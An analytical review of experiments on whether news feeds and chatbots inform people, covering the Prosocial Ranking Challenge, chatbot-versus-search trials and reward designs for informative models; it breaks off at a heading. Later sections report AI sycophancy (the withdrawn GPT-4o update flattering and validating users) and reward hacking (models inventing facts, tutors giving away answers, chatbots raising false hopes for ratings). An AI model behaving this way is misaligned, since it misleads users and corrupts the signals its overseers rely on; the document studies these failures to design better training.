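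Allcott and colleagues (2024) ran a larger deactivation study before the 2020 election and found no significant effect on their index of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested that people without Facebook knew less general news but may also have believed less misinformation. These two effects could easily cancel out in a combined index, which is another reason to report belief in true and false statements separately.

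Together, the deactivation studies suggest that an engagement-ranked Facebook left its users knowing somewhat more about the news than they would have without it. If using Facebook for an hour a day raises news knowledge by about 0.19 SD, a new weight in the ranking formula is unlikely to raise it by 0.2 SD.

### Giving people more news

Adding news has worked better than removing other content, at least when people agree to receive it. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and switch on notifications. Some followed news accounts, while the control group followed accounts on subjects such as cooking or cinema. People in the news group learned more about current affairs and became better at telling true stories from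 false ones.

This is the clearest evidence here that a social media product can inform people within weeks. But the treatment was fairly strong, because notifications reached participants' phones whether or not they opened the app, and researchers had asked them to pay attention to these accounts. A company could send the same notifications, but it could not reproduce the effect of being asked by researchers.

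A feed can ask people to choose their news sources. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, recruited more than 3,000 Facebook users for a five-week experiment. Some saw a list of popular news outlets with a button to follow or unfollow each one. Of those who saw the list without any further encouragement, 73% followed or unfollowed at least one outlet. Most participants said they had never deliberately picked their news sources and had relied on suggestions from Facebook and their friends.

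Across the versions of the list, the outlets people followed became 0.24 SD less partisan. They also became 0.21 SD more reliable, but only when the list included reliability information from the ratings company NewsGuard. Giving people that information without the buttons had no detectable effect.

Participants already had a fair idea of how partisan their sources were (their beliefs correlated with the facts at 0.61), but a much poorer idea of how reliable they were (0.19). This is a problem for any objective based on asking users which sources they trust, and it suggests that a company has to give users some facts about those sources before it can usefully ask.

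Following a page through the experiment more than doubled the chance that someone visited that outlet's website in the next month, but the main outcome was which pages people followed. Braghieri and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, including the one by Altay and colleagues, to argue that following news leads people to know more about it. That is plausible, but people who accept a new page with one click may read it less than people who have agreed to follow it for a study.

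In a smaller trial, *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built a Swiss news app that showed each user articles from across the political spectrum, articles close to their own views, or the latest articles in order. After five weeks, users found the diverse selection about as useful as the one that matched their views, and the diverse selection was associated with greater tolerance of opposing views. But the final sample included only 28 people with the diverse feed and 35 with the matching one. Groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the two feeds could still differ considerably in how useful people find them.

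### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes closest to directly testing whether a feed can leave people better informed, because one of its new rankings was designed to do that. Stray and colleagues had no access to the platforms' own systems, so they used a browser extension. It intercepted the posts that Facebook, X or Reddit was about to show, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that any delay would affect all groups equally.

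The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 users who had completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 were in the control group and between about 1,300 and 1,450 had each of five rankers:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a set of classifiers scored highly for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like.
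- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations.
- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to the topics each user already saw. A quarter of the weight went to left-leaning outlets, a quarter to right-leaning ones and half to the middle.

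The team behind Add News hoped to increase "knowledge, efficacy, political interest, and belief accuracy", according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. The table gives each ranker's effects relative to the control group. The first three columns of results are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

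| Ranker | News knowledge | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | +0.041 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.028 | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.019 | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.019 | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
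| Add News | −0.089 | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

None of the five rankers detectably changed what people knew, and Add News, which was meant to increase knowledge, had the lowest estimated effect on it. Add News did reduce affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Its estimated effect on polarisation was the largest of the five, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* cautions that the experiment was too small to rank the five against each other.

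Add News also made people's experience worse, by 0.068 SD on questions from the Neely index. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant, and that the new posts may have replaced ones people valued. Replacement explains Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which removed nothing and only pushed other posts further down. The team also admits that it had no cycle of user testing, so a company might make the same change with less irritation.

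One question in that index is whether people had learned something useful. Stray and colleagues report only the combined score, so we can't tell whether users of Add News felt they were learning more but enjoying it less, or only enjoying it less.

In the main published result on time spent, the five rankers together reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes (about 7% of the roughly 5.5-minute average) and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes (about 11% of roughly 1.8), but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes (about 11% of roughly 3). Nobody on the project knows why use of X rose.

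Those pooled figures are odd, however, because they match the combined estimates for the two Bridging rankers to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, while a plain average over all five rankers gives −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model may have had few control users to compare them with. The results for single rankers are therefore safer to rely on. For Add News, they show a clear loss of time on Facebook, a possible gain on X and no clear change on Reddit. Over the three platforms combined, the estimate is −0.03 minutes a day with a standard error of 0.17, so people leaving the platforms doesn't explain why they didn't learn more.

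### Why Add News showed no gain in knowledge

Add News changed only a small part of what participants saw. It could supply at most 15% of a user's daily posts. Participants spent about 8.4 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, so if they gave each post equal time, they saw at most about 75 seconds of added news a day. The extension could not change feeds on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling.

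The treatment was also shorter than the six-month experiment. Add News started on 5 October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. Facebook users had received it for eight days when the second survey opened on 29 October, and that same week the software that collected fresh news posts from Facebook stopped working for a time. By the final survey in January, people had received the treatment for eleven to fourteen weeks.

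But the same small dose of posts lowered polarisation and worsened people's experience, and both results are statistically clear. Anyone who attributes the lack of change in news knowledge to the small dose alone has to explain why 75 seconds a day could change people's feelings about the other party.

Part of the answer is that the experiment measured feelings far more precisely than knowledge. For Add News, the standard error is 0.017 SD for polarisation and 0.066 SD for knowledge. To measure knowledge as precisely as polarisation, the researchers would have needed about fifteen times as many people. An effect on knowledge as large as the one on polarisation, 0.044 SD, would have been too small to detect reliably.

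The five-headline test is probably the main cause. The analysis compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which works well for attitudes, because someone who dislikes the other party in September usually still does in January. It works less well for headline scores, because each survey used five new headlines and a score depends heavily on which five they are. The small sample made this worse, since only 3,739 people answered the final survey and about one in seven of them, some 530, had been assigned to Add News.

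With a standard error of 0.066, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 SD (2.8 × 0.066), almost exactly the size of the effect Allcott and colleagues found for giving up Facebook entirely. If Add News had raised knowledge by a more realistic 0.05 SD, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of producing a significant result.

Although the experiment had low power, its result is still somewhat informative. The estimated effect of Add News was −0.089 SD, with a 95% interval from about −0.22 to +0.04. If the true effect were a gain of 0.05 SD, just outside that interval, an estimate this low would occur less than 2% of the time. The data are compatible with a loss, no effect, or a very small gain, but they count against the gain that a company might have hoped for.

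A rough comparison with the deactivation study supports the same conclusion. People who quit Facebook lost 0.19 SD of knowledge. If one minute in twenty on Facebook goes to news, which is only a guess, they also lost three minutes of news a day. At that rate, 75 extra seconds a day would add about 0.08 SD, well above the top of the interval. Added news may well teach less per minute than the news people already see, since some people will scroll past an unfamiliar outlet and others will have already heard the story.

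All this assumes that the test covered the right weeks, which is in some doubt. Stray and colleagues list eleven sets of headlines. The last two cover events from late September and the turn of the year, and none covers October. Either the list omits the headlines for the pre-election survey, or that survey asked about events from before Add News began. If it asked about earlier events, half of the follow-up could not have detected what people learned from the new posts.

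The average may also hide a difference between Democrats and other participants. Across all five rankers, people who were not Democrats scored 0.147 SD lower on news knowledge than expected from the control group, while Democrats scored 0.047 SD higher, which is within the range of chance. The gap between the two groups is nearly four times its standard error. This would be a worrying result for any feed meant to inform everyone.

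The result could also be an artefact of the headlines. The January set included a true story about a congressional panel's findings against the Republican Matt Gaetz and a false one about Donald Trump winning an appeal. If people marked as true whatever suited their party, Democrats would have done better than Republicans on those two. This advantage would cancel out if the model let each party's scores drift separately over time, but Stray and colleagues don't say whether it did. Balancing the statements between the parties, as Angelucci and Prat did, would have removed the doubt.

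Add News probably did little to improve people's knowledge of national political headlines, but the experiment seems to provide almost no evidence about what else they might have learned from it. The other four rankers were never meant to teach people the news, so it is unsurprising that they showed no gain.

Outside researchers will struggle to do much better with the same method. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD with this test would take about fourteen times as many participants. The team screened more than 250,000 people to recruit its participants, spent almost a million dollars, and believes it used up the capacity of the US consumer research industry for several weeks. A longer and better-matched test, or one that reached people's phones, would help more than a larger sample.

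A platform could do all three far more cheaply. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council describe working with Meta employees for two years on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. Also asking those volunteers twenty well-chosen questions about what they know would cost Meta very little.

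## What people learn from talking to a chatbot

The people who got extra news in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had not asked for it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has chosen the subject and wants the answer, which ought to make learning easier. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

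People already learn from ordinary chatbots and search engines, so a team that redesigns a chatbot to inform people has to show more than that its users learn something.

### Chatbots against search engines

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured what people learn from chatbots in randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and the rest used a search engine. The two topics a person did not research served as a control, because people may change their answers after seeing the same statements twice.

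Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among searchers, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10. On a 0-to-1 scale, discernment improved by about 0.05 for chatbot users and about 0.03 for searchers. Both groups spent nine or ten minutes on each topic, though chatbot users finished slightly sooner.

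Using a statistical model that accounts for the unresearched topics, Luettgau and colleagues estimated the effect of doing research at 0.26 on the model's scale. They estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They treat this as good evidence of no difference, partly because the interval covers the whole range they had defined in advance as negligible (−0.05 to 0.05). But the interval also extends well beyond that range, so a chatbot could teach people anywhere from a third less than search to half more.

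The answer key may also have hidden some learning. One statement it marks as false is that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. A few scientists have claimed this, so a diligent participant who found their claims could have lost marks.

In further trials, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with standard instructions, instructions to flatter, or instructions to persuade. The flattering version was given the user's survey answers and told to say what the user wanted to hear. The persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random. Neither made a detectable difference to what people learned (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12).

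That is reassuring up to a point, but the persuasive prompt allowed only accurate information, so the trial did not test a model that invents evidence. The statements also tested whether people knew facts, not whether they had heard the other side's case, which the one-sided readers in the school-merger experiment had missed. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* also acknowledges that models change, and cites other work at the institute suggesting that they are becoming more persuasive.

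In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned, but Google users learned about as much and were similarly confident. ChatGPT users did understand the material they had looked up better than Google users did.

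The models in the AISI trials are now old, and they could not search the web. Chatbots have since gained that ability, and search engines now show AI summaries above their links, so the two tools differ less than they did.

### When people no longer have the tool

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) tested a chatbot very like Ruth's agent on 1,463 California voters in October 2024. Half could ask the chatbot about one of three ballot measures, and it answered only from the state's official voter guide. The other half got the guide's pages on the same measure. Both groups could use what they were given during a quiz.

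On questions that required reading further into the guide, chatbot users were 18% more accurate and 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. On basic questions, which the start of the guide answered, the chatbot did not improve accuracy.

A week later, participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide, and the two groups scored about the same. This quiz measured what people still knew, whereas the first had measured how well they could find answers with the tool open. Being able to find answers is enough for some purposes, since a voter can fill in a postal ballot with the agent open. The second quiz's result is not very precise, because with about 730 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 SD or more, even if nobody dropped out.

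The chatbot made people more curious. When given the chance to look into more ballot measures, participants offered the chatbot were 73% more likely to do so than those offered the guide. This curiosity is valuable, but a company could report the same figure as a rise in engagement.

Participants could keep using their tool between the two quizzes. Those who used the chatbot more scored higher on the second quiz, while those who used the guide more wrote better explanations of how they meant to vote. Participants chose how much to use the tools, so these results may only reflect differences between heavier and lighter users. But they fit a suspicion that chatbots are better at supplying facts than at getting people to think them through.

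### Whether the knowledge is shallower

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people develop deep knowledge by finding sources and piecing them together, and that a chatbot's summary does this work for them. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people learned about a subject, such as growing vegetables, from a language model or from web links. In the main task, they then wrote advice for a friend.

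People who had used a language model put in less time and effort than those who had used web search, and reported shallower knowledge. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from rated advice written by the language model users as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

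Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that the effect remained when both groups got the same facts and when both used the same platform, which suggests that it wasn't caused by the language model supplying worse facts. Melumad and Yun found that adding live web links to the summary did not remove the effect either. A better objection is that participants may have been less motivated than people with a real problem to solve. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone whose own tomato plant is dying has more reason to ask a second question.

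The results conflict with those of the AISI trials partly because the teams measured different things. A person can recognise a true statement after reading one good summary, but writing useful advice requires them to recall, select and connect facts. Chatbot users could therefore do as well as searchers on true-or-false statements and still write less substantial advice.

This can't be the whole explanation, though, because two smaller studies also asked people to write and found no loss of depth. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people listed arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water. They then researched it with a chatbot or a search engine and listed arguments again. Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average, and search engine users with 2.58. The quality of their reasoning was almost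 identical, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4.

In Divekar, Guerra and colleagues' *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students wrote essays on how the internet and the power grid work, each using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. Two science teachers graded the essays without knowing which tool the student had used. They found no difference in depth but rated the ChatGPT essays as more accurate (4.08 out of 5, against 3.6). With seven qualities compared and only 20 students, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

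Neither study is large enough to contradict Melumad and Yun. The standard errors in *Search or Chat?* are consistent with chatbot users finding 0.4 fewer new arguments than searchers, or about 0.2 SD. Its topics were also so familiar that participants had little to learn, and the students in the other study could consult their notes while writing.

Time spent on the task may explain more of the disagreement between these studies than the choice of tool does. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less time than searchers and had shallower knowledge. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent 46% longer (479 seconds against 329) and did just as well. Divekar and colleagues found no clear difference in either time or depth. This explanation is a guess, because none of the studies assigned people to spend more or less time. If it is right, chatbots make learning shallower mainly when they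 let people stop early, which designers can address.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried to make people do more of the thinking. They built a system called Deep3 and randomly assigned 85 participants, mostly students at European universities, to one of four versions of a chatbot:

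- The plain version gave a single full answer, as ordinary chatbots do.
- The "future-self" version explained something, asked the user to explain it back in their own words, and corrected mistakes. The idea came from students who wanted a tool that felt like talking to themselves, only better informed.
- The contrastive version presented counterarguments and plausible wrong answers for the user to deal with.
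- The guided-hints version broke a problem into steps and held back the solution.

Participants used their version to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle with coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers against a marking scheme.

Users of the plain chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. They also came last on the puzzle, with 1.40 out of 4. The future-self group rated its understanding of the concept lowest, at 4.32, and scored 2.36. With both scales converted to run from 0 to 100, the plain group rated itself at 91 and scored 63, while the future-self group rated itself at 83 and scored 79. The conversion is crude, and a group average can hide people who greatly overrate or underrate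 themselves, but the difference between the groups is large.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each of the other versions beat the plain chatbot on graded understanding. Only the difference marked with an asterisk was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Future-self explanations | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive | 0.32 | 0.74 |
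| Guided hints | 0.56 | 1.14* |

Guided hints produced the largest gain, but on a logic puzzle, which is not much like learning about a ballot measure. Learning the concept is a closer match, and explaining things back had the highest estimate there. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 SD or more, so the other figures in the table are suggestive at best.

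The groups also differed in more than effort, because the plain version gave longer answers than the others and lacked their summaries and quizzes. The study did not test participants beforehand, so the groups may have started at different levels, and it did not test them again later. Encouragingly, the four groups' ratings of their workload did not differ detectably.

Other studies of chatbots have found that people's confidence can exceed their knowledge, much as in the illusion of explanatory depth. In an experiment with 922 people in the US and India, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* found that people who got news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at spotting misinformation, particularly in chatbot formats. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more mental engagement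 but scored lower on a test than students using traditional methods.

However, people don't always overrate what a chatbot has taught them. Melumad and Yun's participants felt they had learned less from a language model, and the people who read their advice agreed. In *Search or Chat?*, both groups felt they had learned about the same amount (3.85 and 3.88 out of 5), and they probably had. People's sense of how much they learned can therefore be accurate or the opposite of the truth, and a company can't tell which without testing what they know.

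### Who gains less

These averages may hide large differences between users. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the US and India discussed a party's record on issues such as crime or air quality with a chatbot. Its instructions were to teach from a set of news articles, one idea at a time, and to ask questions. Participants took a multiple-choice test and rated their confidence before and after.

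The more of its output the chatbot devoted to explaining, the more confident people became, but their knowledge did not clearly improve. Furniturewala and colleagues find a statistically significant negative link from explanation through engagement to knowledge, meaning that more explanation went with less learning along this route. This contradicts their conclusion that explanations help people learn by engaging them. One possible reason for the negative link is that long explanations crowd out the user's own thinking. The chatbot wrote about seven words for every one from a participant.

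Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge only among people whose messages contained more words of reflection, such as "realise" and "understand", and people with high political efficacy, meaning that they felt able to understand politics and take part in it. People with low efficacy learned no more from a long conversation than from a short one, but their confidence tended to rise when they asked for help or said they were confused. An agent could therefore make the people who find politics hardest more confident without increasing their knowledge. These are only associations, since nobody assigned people to longer conversations or made them reflect.

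Results also varied with gender and the strength of people's prior views. In the GPT-4o news experiment, women and other participants who were not men gained more knowledge but had larger declines in accuracy. In *Search or Chat?*, people who already held strong views found fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whichever tool they used.

A chatbot can make learning less of a chore for people who know little. Ash and colleagues asked participants how much they would have to be paid to answer another question. Less-informed people asked for less money when they had the chatbot, but only if the researchers had told them how well they were doing. A company could test this cheaply by giving users a short quiz, telling some of them what they got right, and seeing whether they ask more questions.

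### Building some effort into a conversation

Users of the plain chatbot version of Deep3 rated their understanding of the concept higher than the future-self group did, but they learned the least. A company that chose between the versions using these ratings would have shipped the plain chatbot. Ratings at the end of a chat may still show that a product is slow, rude or confusing, but they measure learning poorly, and a team that trains a model on them could end up rewarding the feeling of understanding.

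As with a feed, it is better to question a random sample of users some days after they use the chatbot. In *BallotBot*, the chatbot's advantage was clear while people could use it but undetectable after a week.

There is less evidence that effort helps, but Deep3, the experiments on advice and the longer conversations all suggest that it does. Chatbots also seem to do well in education, where teachers can supply some of the effort. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that linked language models to moderate or large gains in achievement, and stresses that the results depend heavily on teaching and context.

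Features that ask users for effort are easy to design badly. Users of Deep3's contrastive version saw about 2.5 optional questions per task and answered about 0.8. Some users of the future-self version took the request to explain as part of the chatbot's answer and weren't sure they had to respond. Eleftheriou and colleagues also worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable. A company that judges each change by return visits could therefore remove a feature that was teaching people something.

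Most questions don't need any of this. If Ruth asks when the vote on Measure W is, the agent should tell her the date. If she asks how she should vote, it could give her the cost, the purpose and the opponents' point about the state grant in a few sentences, then ask her why the opponents want the town to wait. She might answer that they think borrowing is too expensive. The agent could then explain that they want to wait because the town would lose its chance of a grant by borrowing first. Neither a longer answer nor a five-star rating would have revealed her misunderstanding.

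## Training a conversational model to leave people better informed

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can teach it to agree with a misunderstanding like Ruth's, which is worse than overlooking it. OpenAI used such ratings to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. Any reward for informing people has to avoid encouraging the same sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

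The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own, including changes to memory and to how fresh the model's data was. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't compare models trained with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

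The results of OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive results and decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

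A later investigation by the New York Times put more of the blame on retention. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become the product's main measures of success. A version labelled "HH" won the A/B test because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but management approved it. OpenAI says it checks patterns of use, among other things, in A/B tests, but reports only that users liked the model. The two accounts are compatible, but only the Times reports that return visits decided the test.

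OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looks good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first two measures would probably have stopped this update. Long-term satisfaction is a weaker safeguard, because people don't notice their own false beliefs. A test for flattery also wouldn't detect a polite, accurate reply that leaves out the state grant.

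### Rewarding what a reader can answer

To reward a model for informing people, developers have to score each reply by its effect on someone's knowledge. Training can require over a hundred thousand such scores, far more than a company could get by quizzing people. Researchers therefore mostly use a simulated learner, a language model that plays the reader or student.

Arumae and Liu (2019) applied an early version of this idea to summarisation in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*. They blanked out a name or other key word in each sentence of a human-written abstract of each article. A model then tried to fill the blanks using only the summariser's output, and the summariser earned more reward the better the model did. The summariser could only pick out words and phrases from the article, which prevented it from making things up.

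Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize-then-Answer*, let their model explain the answer to a question in its own words. They multiplied the parts of the reward together, so a fluent explanation that was useless for answering the question earned nothing. Five crowdworkers read each explanation, judged whether it was sufficient and wrote down the answer they inferred from it. A wrong answer counted as a "no". The explanations were much shorter than ones that copied whole sentences, with a compression rate 2.9 times as high, and people found them sufficient 2.5 percentage points more often. With 200 explanations judged per version, that difference could easily be chance, but the shorter explanations were not detectably less sufficient.

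A model that can use its own words can also invent them. Suppose a news agent has learned that questions about ballot measures usually ask about cost. It might insert a plausible figure into its summary of an article that never mentions one. If the guess is right, the simulated reader answers correctly and the agent earns its reward for making something up. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, identify this as a general weakness of rewarding only answerability, and propose a reward with two parts. The first is

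log q(Y | z) − log q(Y)

where z is the summary, Y is the correct answer and q is the probability that a separate model gives to that answer. If the summary raises this probability from 20% to 80%, it earns log 4, or about 1.39. If it raises the probability of an easy answer from 90% to 95%, it earns only 0.05, so the agent can't collect much reward for telling people what they could have guessed.

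The second part similarly measures how much information the summary gives the model about its source text. An invented figure adds no such information. Jeong and colleagues report that, in tests using scientific papers and simulated conversations, their method produced better factual grounding than other training methods. However, the second part only ties a summary to its source, which may itself be wrong.

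### Rewarding the student's probability of the answer

Scoring answers simply as right or wrong wastes information, because an explanation can bring a student much closer to the answer without getting them there. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give credit for such partial progress. Their teacher model sees both a problem and its solution, and writes an explanation connecting the two. A student model then reads the explanation, and the reward is

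r = r_SS − λ·r_KL

r_SS = avg log π_s(solution | explanation, question) + α·min log π_s(solution | explanation, question)

Here π_s is the probability the student gives each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct solution. The average covers the whole solution, and the minimum picks out the token the student found hardest to predict, so the teacher can't neglect one difficult step. The weight α sets how much that token counts. For a one-token solution, raising the student's probability from 1% to 10% earns as much as raising it from 10% to 100%.

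The teacher could earn most of this reward by repeating the solution. The second term, r_KL, therefore compares how likely each word of the explanation is for the teacher, which has the solution, and for the student, which has only the question and the explanation so far. It again combines an average with the worst case, and λ sets its weight. Announcing the answer suddenly is likely for the teacher but not for the student, so it lowers the reward. A chain of small steps lowers it less because the student could almost have predicted each one.

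Cetin and colleagues trained other models on the resulting explanations. Student models with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three sets of hard maths and science problems, compared with 46.6% for those trained on explanations from a much larger model. These tests did not include human learners.

The second term would also cause trouble for a news agent because it penalizes surprising words. That makes sense in a proof, where each step should follow from the last. But the fact that borrowing would rule out a state grant is worth telling someone who asks about Measure W because nobody could predict it from the question. A company could use the first term for facts, but should probably reserve the second for explaining how things work.

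### Penalising a tutor that gives the answer away

Tutoring raises the same problem in conversation. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a tutor model discuss a maths problem with a simulated student, who then tried to solve it several times. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty if any of the models judging the conversation objected, for example because the tutor had revealed the solution.

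With λ = 0.5, a tutor that reveals the solution and gets the student to 100% scores 0.5, while one that only gives hints and gets the student to 60% scores 0.6. Without the penalty, revealing the solution scores much higher, and the model learned to do that.

| Penalty λ | Gain in problems solved (percentage points) | Conversations that revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
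| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The student could still read the conversation while solving the problem, so the larger gains at the top of the table partly measure copying. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead of adjusting the penalty. Their simulated student faces a new variant of the problem and can see its own half of the conversation but none of the tutor's. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

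gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who improves from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, which counts as a gain of 0.25. A tutor that says anything false or gives away the solution gets a fixed penalty instead of its reward for the gain.

These extra rules still made a difference under the harder test. When Macina and colleagues removed them, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the rules in place, while the student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). Training did not remove the habit of giving away the answer because it neither raised nor lowered the score. A reward for knowledge may likewise leave in place any bad habit that doesn't affect the score, which is a good reason to penalise falsehoods directly.

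The tutor also stopped asking students to work on their own, although its requests for them to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves. The benefits of independent work appear over many problems, but the reward covered only one. A news agent rewarded on each conversation separately might similarly never encourage users to check the voter guide themselves.

### Asking for ratings after the outcome

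Ratings of a chatbot's advice are more useful when people give them after seeing the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used delayed ratings to train chatbots that advise shoppers. A simulated customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three televisions and decides whether to buy one. Another AI model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K. After seeing this outcome, a simulated rater compares the conversation with another one. A chatbot can earn a good immediate rating by raising false hopes, but it loses that advantage once the rater knows the outcome.

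Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on later ratings. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if the product failed to meet the buyer's requirement. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 product would have met the requirement scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored zero.

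| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. An A/B test based on the first rating would have slightly favoured the worse chatbot. The participants chose from prepared questions and read prepared answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the chatbots would do in free conversation, but the differences are large.

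Voters rarely get such a clear outcome. Ruth may never find out whether the town would have won the grant, so she can't rate her agent by the result. A company could instead show a sample of users the main facts a reply omitted, then ask them to rate the reply again. If Ruth's rating fell after she read about the grant, the agent would lose reward for omitting it.

### Making replies easy to check

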